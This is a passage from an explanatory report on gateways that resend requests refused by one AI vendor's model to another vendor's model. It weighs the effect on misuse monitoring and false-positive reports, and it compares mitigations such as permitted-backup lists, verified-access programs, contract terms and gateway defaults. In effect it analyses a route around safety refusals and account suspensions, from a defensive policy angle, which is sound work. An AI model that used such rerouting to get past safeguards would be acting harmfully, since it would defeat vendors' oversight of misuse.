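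The second vendor sees an unrepresentative sample of the traffic. In the first version of the example, 20 of the 10,000 requests, or 0.2%, are both harmful and refused. If the backup receives only the 400 refused requests, 5% of its traffic is harmful, which is 25 times the concentration. The gateway typically forwards the requests unchanged, so nothing in them shows that another model has already refused them. The other 95% are harmless, but they have already triggered one vendor's filter, so they may well trigger another's.

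According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company monitors traffic to its most cyber-capable models and may temporarily revoke access when suspicious activity passes a threshold. A security firm that uses one of these models as its backup could therefore lose access to it because of requests that Claude refused first. If the firm labels each end user with a `safety_identifier`, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after warnings and human review. Otherwise, it may suspend the whole organisation.

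The first vendor also loses reports of wrongly blocked requests. Anthropic asks users to submit these reports, and says the data it retains helps it identify false positives as well as attacks. An operator whose backup model has already answered the patient has little reason to file a report, so fallback can slow the vendor's correction of false positives.

Only the gateway holds a record of both attempts. A company running LiteLLM could search its logs for users whose requests one vendor keeps refusing and another keeps answering. Anthropic's newer system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, could help. It lets customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, where automated systems look for signs of serious misuse and send warnings to the customer's staff. Those staff could compare the warnings with the gateway's logs, if they have access to them. But the system monitors only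 Claude traffic, and Help Net Security reported in November that it was still in private beta, with customers including Salesforce and Stripe.

The loss is real but easy to overstate, because a determined attacker can open accounts with several vendors without using a gateway, and none of the vendors will see the whole pattern. Anthropic has also accepted part of the loss. According to its *Covered Models*, eligible customers can use Fable models without data retention until the new system is ready, though the real-time classifiers still apply. This suggests that Anthropic considers the record valuable but not essential for customers it has approved.

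Anthropic's own fallback preserves most of the record. The retention rule covers only Fable and Mythos, but on its API Anthropic applies the setting to a whole workspace (a customer's separate project area). When a question falls back from Fable 5 to Opus 5 in the same workspace, Anthropic presumably keeps the records from both models.

### Who can respond, and how far each response reaches

The available responses to refusal-triggered fallback belong to different parties, and several of them stop at the edge of one company's systems.

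| Response | Who can apply it | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on backup models | The vendor, on its own API; the operator, through its gateway settings | Requests that a gateway or the customer's code resends |
| Charges for refusals | The vendor | A chain that pays for one refusal and moves on |
| Categories with no fallback | The vendor | Other vendors' models, if they can answer the request |
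| Verified access | The vendor, for applicants it approves | People with no profession to verify |
| Contract terms | The vendor, against its own customers | Answers from another vendor's model |
| Leaving refusals out of the default triggers | The gateway company | Operators who add them back |

Anthropic's list of permitted backups is the most precise of these limits because the company chooses each model knowing what it can do, but the list applies only to Anthropic's own API. Operators can set limits across every vendor they use. They know less about what each model can do, but they can at least restrict backups to models whose usage policies they have read.

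Charging for refusals deters repeated attempts more than it deters fallback, because a gateway that moves to another vendor after the first refusal pays for only one. At about half a cent for a short request, all 400 refusals in the example would cost about $2, even if Anthropic charged for every category, and 95% of that would be for harmless requests. If the charge affects a gateway's users at all, it probably makes them send biology questions to another vendor first.

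Withholding a fallback works best when the vendor is protecting something that exists only in its own model. If a gateway resends a refused `reasoning_extraction` request to Gemini, for example, Gemini can't reveal Claude's reasoning. Cybersecurity and biology knowledge, however, isn't limited to one vendor's model. If Anthropic offered no fallback for refusals in those areas, another vendor's model might answer the same request, and customers with harmless questions would have more reason to route refused requests to other vendors.

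Verified access removes some of the legitimate demand for fallback, because checking who is asking can settle dual-use cases that a classifier can't easily judge from the wording of a request. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program now has three tiers and gives approved security professionals fewer interruptions. Independent researchers can apply only for the Defense tier, and on Amazon Bedrock the program is open only to customers with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. OpenAI runs a similar program for security work that gives vetted defenders fewer refusals but still blocks activity such as credential theft. Its Life Science Research Special Access Program accepts only select institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI admits that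 its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers. A graduate student with a reasonable question about toxins may not qualify for any of these programs.

Approval from one vendor doesn't apply at another, and it may not apply through a gateway. OpenAI ties it to a particular person or service, organisation, project and model, so a commercial gateway that sends requests through its own OpenAI account presumably wouldn't have its customer's approval. Botcrawl reports that OpenAI may also limit access to its more permissive models on third-party platforms, where it knows less about the user and the purpose. A verified professional who uses a gateway may therefore get more refusals than one who connects directly, and so have more reason to add a backup.

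According to Help Net Security, Anthropic lets Claude Enterprise customers use Mythos 5.2 without joining the verification program, but only through Claude Security, a tool that scans code for vulnerabilities. Limiting what the model can be used for, instead of who can use it, would help a company whose routine security checks keep triggering a fallback, but not Rota's patients or anyone else with a general question.

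A vendor's contract terms can apply to a gateway company as well as an operator. All of LLM Gateway's customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 over a usage-policy matter with Anthropic. But a vendor's terms mainly govern the use of its own models, so if Claude declines a request and Gemini answers it, Google's terms cover the answer. Anthropic could forbid customers to resend refused requests to competitors, but it would struggle to detect violations because it sees only the refusal. A ban would also cover the patient's vaccine question, and regulators might ask whether its purpose was safety or keeping customers.

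Suspending an account is a stronger penalty, but fallback can weaken that too. While access is suspended, OpenAI returns an error with the code `cyber_policy`. A gateway that falls back on any error would treat the suspension like an outage and send the traffic to the next vendor. The application would keep running, and its developers might not notice the suspension for a while. Operators of such a gateway should set an alert for that code.

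Gateway companies are in the best position to prevent accidental fallback on refusals, since they write the default triggers. LLM Gateway, Kong and ngrok already leave content-filter errors out of theirs. In the example, an operator who kept such a default would leave 380 harmless requests unanswered to stop 5 harmful ones, or 19 if the backup were unfiltered. Many operators would reasonably reject that tradeoff, and they could turn fallback on refusals back on.

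A separate setting for refusals would serve both groups better than either default. LiteLLM's content-policy list comes close, but blocked requests go to the general list if the operator hasn't set one. A gateway could leave the setting empty by default, return refusals to the application, and explain the choice when the operator first adds a backup. For Claude models, it could suggest a starting list, because Anthropic publishes each model's permitted backups in machine-readable form. Adding Gemini to that list would then be a deliberate choice by the operator.
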